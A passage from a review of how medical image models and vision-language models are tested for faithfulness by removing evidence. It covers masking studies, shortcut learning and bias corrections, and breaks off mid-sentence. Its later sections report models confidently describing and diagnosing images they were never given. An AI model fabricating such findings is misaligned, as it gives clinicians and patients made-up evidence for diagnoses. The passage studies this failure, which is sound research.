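|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random order by 0.008, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the gap is 0.176 and the intervals are far apart. Grad-CAM's area hardly differs between the two removal rules, so nearly all of the increase in the gap comes from the change in random order's area.

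The black patches had a value ten standard deviations below the average, darker than anything in the test scans, so confidence collapsed wherever they were placed. If the model gave every scan the same three probabilities, its confidence averaged over the three classes would be exactly 1/3, because the probabilities add up to 1. An area of 0.355 therefore suggests that the output was nearly constant soon after the first patches went black. With attention masking, removing random patches lowers confidence only gradually, so a good ranking can be distinguished from a random one.

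Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking as the most principled rule. In their results, however, changing only the fill to the scan's minimum intensity achieves most of the benefit, with a gap of 0.153. This alternative matters for convolutional networks, which cannot skip patches.

The breast MRI paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the removal rule seems overstated, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places under all four rules, and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. Grad-CAM also did best in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), which used images of blood cells and breast ultrasound. The figures for GMAR are less certain, because the breast MRI paper lists GMAR's area under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

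Much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from computing its maps for a specific diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps over all three diagnoses, Grad-CAM's deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for plain last-layer attention.

The classifier was mediocre, with an accuracy of 0.57, and it recognized only 53 per cent of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that an explanation should be faithful to a model whether or not the model is good. But a model whose predictions start with low confidence has less confidence to lose, and a better model might rely on different parts of the scan. The comparison between removal rules seems more likely to hold for other models than the ranking of methods, because the difference between rules has a plausible cause that does not depend on the classifier's accuracy.

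### Subtracting the effect of the replacement

A tester can also accept that any replacement disturbs the model, measure the disturbance separately and subtract it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, did this with two models that estimate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from ultrasound clips. They filled the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound image, then did the same to a control region of equal area. If $\hat e$ is the original estimate, the model's dependence on the ventricle is

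$$u=|\hat e_{\text{ventricle}}-\hat e|-|\hat e_{\text{control}}-\hat e|.$$

Replacing the ventricle changed a convolutional network's estimate six times as much as replacing the control region, but only twice as much for a transformer. In 62 per cent of the transformer's cases, replacing the ventricle had no clear effect, and neither did replacing the area highlighted by its saliency map, compared with 13 per cent for the convolutional network. The saliency maps reflected little of this difference, overlapping the ventricle 3.55 times as much as chance for the transformer and 4.20 times for the convolutional network.

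The result also depended on how many frames Han and Kim altered. The ratio of two appeared only when they altered all 32. Altering the ventricle in only the two frames that experts had traced moved the transformer's estimate by 0.0173, against 0.0182 for the control region, as if the model did not use the ventricle. A test of structured removal has to remove every copy of the evidence, or it measures how well the model can use the remaining copies.

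Repeating the measurement with new random fills gave similar values of $u$, with a reliability between 0.90 and 0.98. The subtraction still assumes that the fill disturbs the model equally in both places, but random pixels in the middle of the heart may disturb it more than the same pixels near the edge.

### Realistic fills and training with gaps

Another remedy is to replace removed features with realistic values. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that attributions computed with the usual baselines can miss a disease. In oesophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet, the sign of disease may be an absence of pressure waves. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros therefore gives the diseased area almost no attribution.

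Geiger and colleagues generate a healthy version of the same patient's recording and use it as the baseline. This gave more faithful attributions on three medical datasets. One of their two generators uses the classifier to make the recording look healthy, which risks circularity, but the other does not use the classifier.

Filling the removed part of a scan with healthy-looking tissue is useful for asking what distinguishes a patient from a healthy person. It is less suitable for testing what happens when that part is missing, because it removes evidence of disease and adds evidence of health, so a fall in the disease score reflects both changes. Image generators can also add content that was not in the original. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills patches of photographs using a generator steered towards the classifier's second-choice class.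 It fills at most half of each image because the generator often just adds another object when filling more.

Training on incomplete inputs prepares a model for missing features. After Jain and colleagues trained their convolutional network with half of the image patches blacked out, they could again use deletion tests to distinguish its LIME explanations from random ones. The same training had little effect on the transformer that skipped patches.

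Such training can reduce accuracy somewhat on complete inputs. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a classifier on complete images and on copies in which noise covered part of the image. The noise matched the image's average brightness and contrast. The table compares the classifier's percentage accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same design.

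| Task | Ordinary network, complete images | Trained with masks, complete images | Trained with masks, masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Lung CT | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

The loss on complete images is about one percentage point at most. The last column is weak evidence of stability under other removals, because a second network had learned which regions to keep. On some of the medical images, that network could meet its masking target largely by hiding black background.

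### MCal: correcting the outputs

All these remedies change the input or the model. Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper one, MCal, which leaves both alone and corrects the model's outputs. Before a classifier reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class. Write $z(x')$ for the list of $m$ raw scores that the model gives a masked copy $x'$ of an input $x$. MCal replaces it with $Wz(x')+b$, where $W$ is an $m\times m$ matrix and $b$ a list of $m$ numbers. It chooses them to minimize

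$$\mathcal L(W,b)=\mathbb E_{(x,x')}\left[-\ln\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(Wz(x')+b\bigr)_{\hat y(x)}\right].$$

The softmax function converts scores into probabilities, and $\hat y(x)$ is the class the model predicted for the complete input. The loss is therefore small when the corrected output for the masked copy gives a high probability to that class, whether or not it matches the true diagnosis.

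MCal fits only 20 numbers for the brain scans, which have four classes (three kinds of tumour and no tumour). Fitting took no more than five seconds in the runs Sridhar and colleagues timed. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. This does not guarantee the lowest possible missingness bias, because the procedure does not minimize that bias directly.

Suppose masking lowers every scan's tumour score by 2 and leaves its healthy score unchanged. A scan with a tumour score of 3 and a healthy score of 2 then has a tumour score of 1, so its prediction flips from tumour to healthy. Adding 2 to every masked scan's tumour score restores all the original predictions. A correction can separate masked tumour scans from masked healthy ones only if their scores do not overlap completely.

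MCal comes close to the standard that Covert, Kim and Lee set for predictions after a removal. With enough data and a flexible enough correction, its loss is lowest when, among inputs with the same masked scores, the corrected probability of each class equals the share of those inputs that the model assigned to that class before masking. MCal should therefore lower the model's confidence when a mask hides the only evidence.

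Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on three kinds of medical data. For a vision transformer, they blacked out image patches; for the language model Llama 3.1, they replaced words in exam questions with a placeholder; and for XGBoost, they set columns of tabular data to their averages. The table shows the missingness bias with no remedy and with four alternatives. "Other fill" means average-coloured patches for images and deleted words for text. "Built-in" means attention masking for the vision transformer and Llama 3.1, and XGBoost's own handling of missing values.

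| Data | No remedy | Other fill | Fine-tuning on masked inputs | Built-in | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest radiographs) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue slides) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
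| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and fine-tuning has the lowest on brain MRI. The comparison favours MCal, though, because MCal used a separate correction for each masking level, while one fine-tuned model was applied to all levels. When MCal used a single correction for all levels, it usually did worse than fine-tuning.

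Small differences in the table probably mean little. For tabular data, the paper describes both "no remedy" and "other fill" as filling in the column average, yet their values for Breast Cancer are 0.102 and 0.144. MCal's improvements are far larger than this difference.

Attention masking helped less on these medical images than Jain and colleagues' results would suggest, and it slightly increased the bias on brain MRI. Skipping a patch avoids adding a black square but still removes evidence, and the formula includes the effects of both the square and the lost evidence. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values doubled the bias on one table and nearly tripled it on another, probably because XGBoost learns which branch to send missing values down from gaps in its training data, and these tables had too few.

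On brain MRI, SHAP and LIME explanations also had better sufficiency scores with MCal, meaning the top-ranked patches alone came closer to reproducing the original confidence. Some of this gain may not come from better rankings, because a corrected model loses less confidence under almost any ranking. A comparison with random rankings of the same patches would separate the two effects.

### Corrections that keep the order of the classes

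ReCalX, from *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), corrects calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives many cases an 80 per cent probability of disease, about 80 per cent of them have it. ReCalX divides all of an input's raw scores by one number, the temperature, and fits a separate temperature for each range of masking levels. Dividing by a positive number makes the probabilities more or less extreme but keeps the classes in the same order, so ReCalX, unlike MCal, cannot change which class comes first.

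On a credit dataset, replacing features with their averages gave one neural network a calibration error of up to 0.476. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only on complete inputs, raised the maximum to 0.596, while ReCalX lowered it to 0.053. For a second network on the same data, ReCalX reduced the maximum only from 0.083 to 0.077.

The better probabilities led to somewhat better attributions. On an electricity-price dataset, Decker and colleagues removed the three features that SHAP ranked highest and retrained the model. Loss rose by 33 per cent when they had ranked the features with ReCalX and by 24 per cent without it. On photographs, attributions made with ReCalX also changed less when the researchers slightly altered the input.

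They also prove an upper limit on how far poor calibration can distort a single explanation, but it is too loose to be useful for Shapley values of probabilities. At 90 per cent confidence, the limit on mean squared distortion is always at least 4.29. Each Shapley value lies between −1 and 1, so the mean squared distortion can never exceed 4.

ReCalX never changes the top class, so it cannot reduce missingness bias as the formula defines it. If black patches change a prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", ReCalX can only lower the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

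### Whether the corrected model is still the model in use

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained model is not the one the attributions describe, and this objection also applies to MCal. The original model classifies the masked brain scan as healthy, but the corrected model may not, so an attribution built from corrected predictions describes the original model combined with its correction.

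Correcting each masking level separately can break a basic property of Shapley values, that a feature the model ignores receives zero attribution. Suppose a model ignores $x_2$ and has a raw score of 1 when $x_1$ is present and 0 when it is absent. If the fitted correction adds 0.4 when one feature is missing and 0.6 when both are, $x_2$ receives a Shapley value of $-0.3$.

| Features present | Original score | Corrected score |
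|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1.4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1.0 |

Adding $x_2$ lowers the corrected score by 0.2 when $x_1$ is absent and by 0.4 when it is present, so $x_2$ receives an attribution of −0.3. The attribution of $x_1$ falls from 1.0 to 0.7. ReCalX can produce the same kind of error when adding a feature moves an input from one temperature to another. A single correction for all masking levels avoids this error because it gives equal outputs for equal original scores, but it removes less bias.

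The corrections can change decisions that depend on a risk threshold, although they are often defended as leaving the original decisions alone. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal did not harm accuracy on complete inputs, and ReCalX keeps the top class by design. But suppose a lender refuses applicants above a 10 per cent risk of default. A temperature of 2 turns an estimated risk of 8 per cent into 23 per cent, so the applicant would now be refused even though "no default" remains the more likely class. To keep its original decisions, the lender would have to use the original scores for decisions and the corrected ones only for explanations, which would then be based on different scores from the decisions they explain.

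A better reply is to deploy the altered model. For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes fine-tuning a language model to handle any combination of hidden words, then using that same model to make the predictions. A test that hides words therefore examines the deployed model itself. A hospital could do the same with a classifier trained on masked scans, if it accepts a loss of accuracy like the one Formby and colleagues measured. It could also install MCal as a permanent last step, which would suit a purchased model that it cannot retrain but whose raw scores it can read.

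If the hospital keeps the original model, the right test depends on whether parts of the input will be missing in practice. Black patches used only to compute an attribution are part of the explanation method, so it makes sense to correct for their side effects. But if an anonymization program blacks out the corners of every scan and the model then misses tumours, the bias is a fault that will affect patients, and testing a corrected copy would conceal it. The hospital should measure the installed model's flip rate with those same black corners, then repeat the measurement with any correction it plans to install.

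## Medical image models tested without the relevant anatomy or image

Hiding a few patches of a scan tests how well a model tolerates losing part of its evidence, while hiding a whole organ or withholding the image tests whether the model was using that evidence at all. A prediction that stays the same after such a removal suggests that the model may rely on a shortcut, but does not prove it, because some of the evidence may remain.

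### Chest radiographs without lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran this test on PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest radiographs. They used 93,203 images in which a segmentation program had traced the lungs. The models had to recognize five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion).

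The researchers made five versions of the dataset. One kept the images whole, two hid the lungs, and two kept only the lungs. In each pair, one version used the lungs' traced outline and the other used a rectangular box around them. For each of the five versions, the researchers trained five copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on photographs, and they tested every copy on all five versions.

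When the training and test images had the same kind of mask, the AUROC for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 across the five versions. The lowest AUROC for pneumonia was 0.74, from models trained and tested with a box over the lungs. For comparison, Sourget and colleagues fitted a logistic regression using only each patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUROC was 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. A network may be able to infer those three facts from the shoulders or neck, so they could account for part of its score but not all.

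The models trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone for all five conditions. When the images showed only the area within the lungs' outline, the AUROC for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis was close to 0.5 or below it. Scores rose considerably when the images showed everything in a box around the lungs, which included some of the surroundings. Enlarging the mask over the lungs lowered scores most only after it covered most of the image, and the AUROC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image.

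### Eye photographs without the optic disc

The second dataset, Chákṣu, contains 1,345 photographs of the retina from three cameras. Doctors look for glaucoma mainly in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and compare the width of the hollow at the disc's centre with the width of the whole disc. Sourget and colleagues used the same five kinds of mask, with the disc in place of the lungs.

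| Images used for training and testing | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Disc only, within its outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, within a box | 0.64 |
| Disc hidden along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden under a box | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the models performed close to chance, as they should if the disc holds the evidence. In a further test, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the glaucoma images. Every enlargement, even the smallest, raised the AUROC of the models trained on discs alone to 1.0. These models seem to have used a shortcut, treating a large visible area as a sign of glaucoma.

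Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and it varies between populations, so a model that relies on it could do badly in groups with unusually large or small discs. Hiding the disc could not have revealed this reliance, because the test removed the region that contained the shortcut. Reliance on disc size may also explain part of the 0.78 for discs alone.

### SHAP maps and a radiologist's reading

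Sourget and colleagues also made SHAP maps of the predictions. For an enlarged heart, the maps highlighted the heart and, if present, a pacemaker. Pacemakers often accompany the condition but do not cause it. In images without lungs, the maps highlighted areas near the edge of the film that have no obvious medical meaning.

On the eye photographs, SHAP highlighted the disc and the image border, which differs between cameras. An attribution map shows where the evidence is but not which property of that location mattered, so it cannot show whether the model used the hollow in the disc or only the disc's size. It may also miss a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

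A radiology resident with five years of experience then read 75 of the radiographs, three for each combination of condition and mask. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which the outline mask leaves visible. This supports the view that the networks used information that doctors do not use. But there was only one reader, who also found the complete images difficult, partly because nothing showed the direction of the beam, so the masks may not explain all 33 misses.

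### Explanations other than shortcuts

Some disease may have remained visible, because fluid around the lung can extend beyond the traced outline and the heart lies between the lungs. But the networks still did well with the box, which covers much more of the fluid and the heart. Sick patients also differ from healthy ones in ways that no lung mask hides, such as tubes, implants and posture, and these can predict the label without showing the disease.

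The outline might also reveal the diagnosis, because fluid or collapse changes the lung's shape. A box removes the shape, but its height and width still depend on the lungs. The experiment with enlarged discs shows how readily a network can learn such a clue. Using a box of the same size and position on every image would have removed this clue.

Missingness bias is a poor explanation for the high scores on images without lungs. Shifting every image's score equally leaves the AUROC unchanged, and unpredictable shifts would usually push it towards 0.5. The bias could, however, explain why the models trained on full images did so badly on lungs alone, because those images may have been too unfamiliar. The network's internal representations of full images had an average similarity (where 1 means identical direction) of 0.90 to those of images without lungs, but only 0.76 to those of lungs alone.

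Training on masked images avoids testing a model on a kind of image it wasn't trained on but, as with remove and retrain, the new model may work differently from the original. *Mask of truth* is persuasive on the radiographs because it tests both retrained and original networks. The retrained networks learned to use information outside the lungs, and the networks trained on full images also did well without the lungs.

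In an earlier study described by Sourget and colleagues, Bissoto and colleagues (2019) removed the lesion from photographs of skin and trained melanoma classifiers on the rest. Those classifiers still did better than chance, so the surrounding skin and the way the photograph was taken must carry some information about the diagnosis. But the study both trained and tested classifiers on images without lesions, so it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on complete photographs would ignore the lesion.

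Hemelings and colleagues (2021) used the same design for glaucoma and obtained good results with the optic disc removed, whereas the results on Chákṣu were near chance. Their model was not necessarily using a shortcut, since glaucoma also thins the nerve fibres around the disc. The removal test cannot show whether a prediction that remains accurate reflects a shortcut or a discovery, because judging that requires medical knowledge.

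Sourget and colleagues expected shortcuts learned on PadChest to fail elsewhere, and tested all the models on ChestX-ray14, an American dataset. Models trained without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, which fits the prediction, but the low scores could also come from testing on complete images, which these models had not been trained on. Models trained on lungs alone, which could not have used the background, did about as badly, scoring between 0.51 and 0.67.

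### COVID-19 radiographs

In the first two years of the pandemic, many groups built networks to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs and reported accuracies well above 90 per cent. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) used explanation methods to show that such networks relied on confounding factors. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of these factors was the patient's position during the scan.

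If the shortcuts lie outside the lungs, blacking out everything except the lungs should remove them. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen tried this with four networks in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022). They used COVIDxB8, a popular dataset that takes its non-COVID cases from one repository and its COVID-19 cases from five others. For comparison, they also used BIMCV, which takes both groups from the same 11 medical centres in the Valencia region of Spain.

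The table gives precision and recall for networks trained on COVIDxB8. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of COVID-19 cases that the network finds. Half of the test images were positive, so random guessing would give a precision of 0.5.

| Network | COVIDxB8, full images | COVIDxB8, lungs only | BIMCV, full images | BIMCV, lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
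| VGG19 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.43 |
| ResNet50 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.51 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.71 |

Retraining the networks on the lungs alone barely changed their results, which were still very good on COVIDxB8 and little better than guessing on BIMCV. Dhont and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, which also affect the lungs. Their mask preserved the outline of the lungs, so differences in shape may also have contributed.

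In another test, on full images, Dhont and colleagues showed directly that the networks had learned where an image came from. They trained networks on positive cases from COVIDxB8 and negative cases from BIMCV, then reversed the sources in the test. The networks identified only 4 to 8 per cent of the COVID-19 cases, while a coin toss would have identified about half.

The saliency maps identified only part of what needed to be removed. For the networks trained on full images, the maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including places where radiographs carry printed text. Masking those areas did not solve the problem. The retrained networks did just as well without them, because the pixels inside the lungs also distinguished the sources.

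Researchers can test for some shortcuts without altering any image. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is easy to recognize on a radiograph. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained a classifier on the CheXpert dataset and tested how well it separated patients with pneumothorax from patients without it. Its AUROC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax patient had a drain and 0.77 when none did. The two groups may also differ in severity, so the drain may not explain the whole gap. The lower figure is more relevant to care because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis.

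### Hiding a finding from a vision-language model

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, have an additional source of shortcuts because they may guess the answer from the question alone. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. The systems were five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and one image classifier that received only the image.

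In 452 of the cases, radiologists had drawn a box around the finding in question, so the correct answer was always yes. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out that box. As a control, they blacked out an equal area either in a distant corner or in a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror position on the other side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed for the four systems whose answers depended meaningfully on the image.

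| System | Finding hidden | Corner hidden | Comparable area hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO (image classifier) | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

Hiding the finding changed more answers than hiding an equal area elsewhere, so the black rectangle alone cannot explain the whole effect, although it explains most of it for Qwen3-VL-32B. Using only the corner as a control would have led to an overestimate of how much these systems depend on the finding.

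Most correct answers stayed the same when the finding was masked, partly for reasons that don't imply a fault in the models. In 176 cases, the finding was marked with several boxes and the mask covered only one. A black box over an enlarged heart is also as large as the heart, so its size may reveal the answer. The image classifier changed only 1 per cent of its correct answers on enlarged hearts.

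Swapping the radiograph for another patient's avoids artificial masks. The four systems changed 48 to 60 per cent of their correct answers when the new patient differed on the finding, and 18 to 26 per cent when the new patient had the same status and the correct answer had not changed. They therefore use the image, but unreliably. Of the other vision-language models, LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to everything, and Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often under both swaps.

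When the whole image was removed, the models' responses depended on what replaced it. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered and kept 64 per cent of its correct answers. When the replacement was random noise or a photograph of a cat, both models answered "no" whenever they answered. Testing only one of these conditions would have been misleading about how the models behave when a radiograph is missing.

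Accuracy on complete inputs barely reflected these differences. One language model without image access scored 55.3 per cent overall, higher than LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B. It scored 91.8 per cent on the 452 cases with marked findings because it usually answered yes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 per cent.

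### Examination questions without their images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) withheld the images from multiple-choice questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six models.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
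| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

These figures alone do not show that anything is wrong, because each question includes a short case history and a good doctor could answer many of them without the picture. So Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the images and 37.7 without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4 and 37.1. GPT-4o had the steepest fall, to 3.4 per cent, because it usually refused to answer without the images, which was the most sensible response.

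The answer choices seem to have supplied much of the missing information. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong choices with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20 per cent. With images, its accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent, since the unrelated choices were easy to rule out. GPT-5 may have learned which diagnosis tends to be correct in a familiar set of choices, or its training data may have included the published questions.

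In 40 further cases, the image was replaced with one that made a different choice correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, which the paper interprets as brittle reliance on learned associations between images and answers. These accuracies are also strong evidence that GPT-5 uses the image, because they add up to 135 per cent. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so its two accuracies could add up to at most 100 per cent.

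Later studies found that the loss varies greatly between sets of questions. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 2,579 questions in 11 Japanese licensing examinations. Proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost an average of 5.7 percentage points on the questions for physicians and 39.8 on those for public health nurses. These are net losses, because removing the image also turns some wrong answers into right ones. Xun and colleagues therefore count the changes in each direction separately.

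Two versions of one model can also score almost the same with images but very differently without them. In *PathoJev* (2026), the smaller version of a model for analysing tissue slides scored 94.6 per cent on a set of pathology questions, and the larger version scored 95.1 per cent. Without the images, their scores fell to 62.1 and 86.2 per cent respectively.

A model given both a medical image and a written report may be almost as accurate without the image. *ModaLens* (2026) tested a model that received a radiology report, an image and a question. Its accuracy was 93.1 per cent with all three inputs, 91.3 per cent without the image and 77.3 per cent without the report. Answering yes every time would have scored 84.6 per cent, which is higher than the model's score without the report. The model would therefore look stable if a scan failed to load, but it would be nearly useless if the report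 had not yet arrived.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

A model asked about an image it was not given may describe one anyway, which Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call the mirage effect. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest radiographs to car number plates, but attached no images. Every model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in more than 60 per cent of cases on average. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

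Models can invent either normal findings or disease, and both can cause harm. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest radiograph that did not exist and found nothing abnormal. Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on a nonexistent brain scan. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses 200 times in each of five medical fields. It named diseases much more often than it called the image normal, and heart attacks and melanomas were among the common answers.

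The model gives these descriptions as the reasons for its diagnosis, so they are also explanations. They can look just like its descriptions of a real scan, so a reader could not tell from them that the evidence was missing. This is an extreme case of an explanation that stays stable when features are removed but does not reflect what the model used.

Asadi and colleagues also ran standard tests without images. The table gives results for two of the medical tests. The accuracies without images were calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

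| Model | MicroVQA, with image | MicroVQA, without | MedXpertQA-MM, with image | MedXpertQA-MM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 65.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 77.8 | 37.9 |

The paper concludes that, for every model and test, the accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Its own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM. The paper also divides each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. This ratio exaggerates how well models perform without images, because random guessing also produces some correct answers. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 keeps 67 per cent of its accuracy by this measure, but 52 per cent if the 20 per cent expected from random guessing is first subtracted from both accuracies.

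Prompt wording also affected GPT-5.1, which did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Developers often use such prompts to find questions that need no image, so they probably miss some of them.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest radiographs, without the images. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the large vision-language models and scored over 10 per cent higher than radiologists on average. It can only have learned patterns in the questions and answers, so a high score on this collection is weak evidence that a model can read radiographs.

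The proposed remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. On MicroVQA, this removed 77 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent. That is below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five choices, which suggests that the method overcorrects. Because it deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, the remaining guesses are all wrong. If the model guesses the same way when the image is present, it will get those questions wrong again.

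### Newer models and invented diagnoses

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, found large differences between three newer models. Each prompt asked for a diagnosis of a chest radiograph, a brain scan or a skin mole, and stated that one image was attached, although none was. Vohra combined each of these three image types with 12 combinations of patient age, sex and race, and ran each of the 36 resulting prompts 100 times.

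GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 prompts. For prompts about a 32-year-old Black man or woman with a chest radiograph, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 always refused 30 of the prompts, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 per cent of its answers about a 65-year-old white man with a mole. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused.

Small changes in wording could reverse a model's behaviour. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time, while GPT-5.4 made up diagnoses about as often as before. Testing only one phrasing would have given a false impression of how safe Claude was.

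Whether a tester finds a refusal can also depend on which part of the answer they check. The models had to give their diagnosis and their reasoning in separate fields. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the reasoning mentioned that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained melanoma. A doctor who read the whole answer might notice the problem, but a hospital program that copied only the diagnosis would record melanoma with no sign that the image was missing.

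Withholding the image may do less harm in conversation, where a patient can describe the problem in words. *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated consultations about skin conditions with and without a photograph. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 rated the safety of all the advice, including their own, from 1 to 5. Without the photograph, the rating fell by an average of 0.18 across the four models that gave advice. It fell by 0.29 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.17 for GPT-5.2, although the uncertainty for GPT-5.2 was large enough that there may have been no drop.

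### Training models to decline

Ordinary training does little to discourage answers without evidence. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that reads the image with the best possible model that ignores it. If $Q$ is the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer, the difference between their average training losses is

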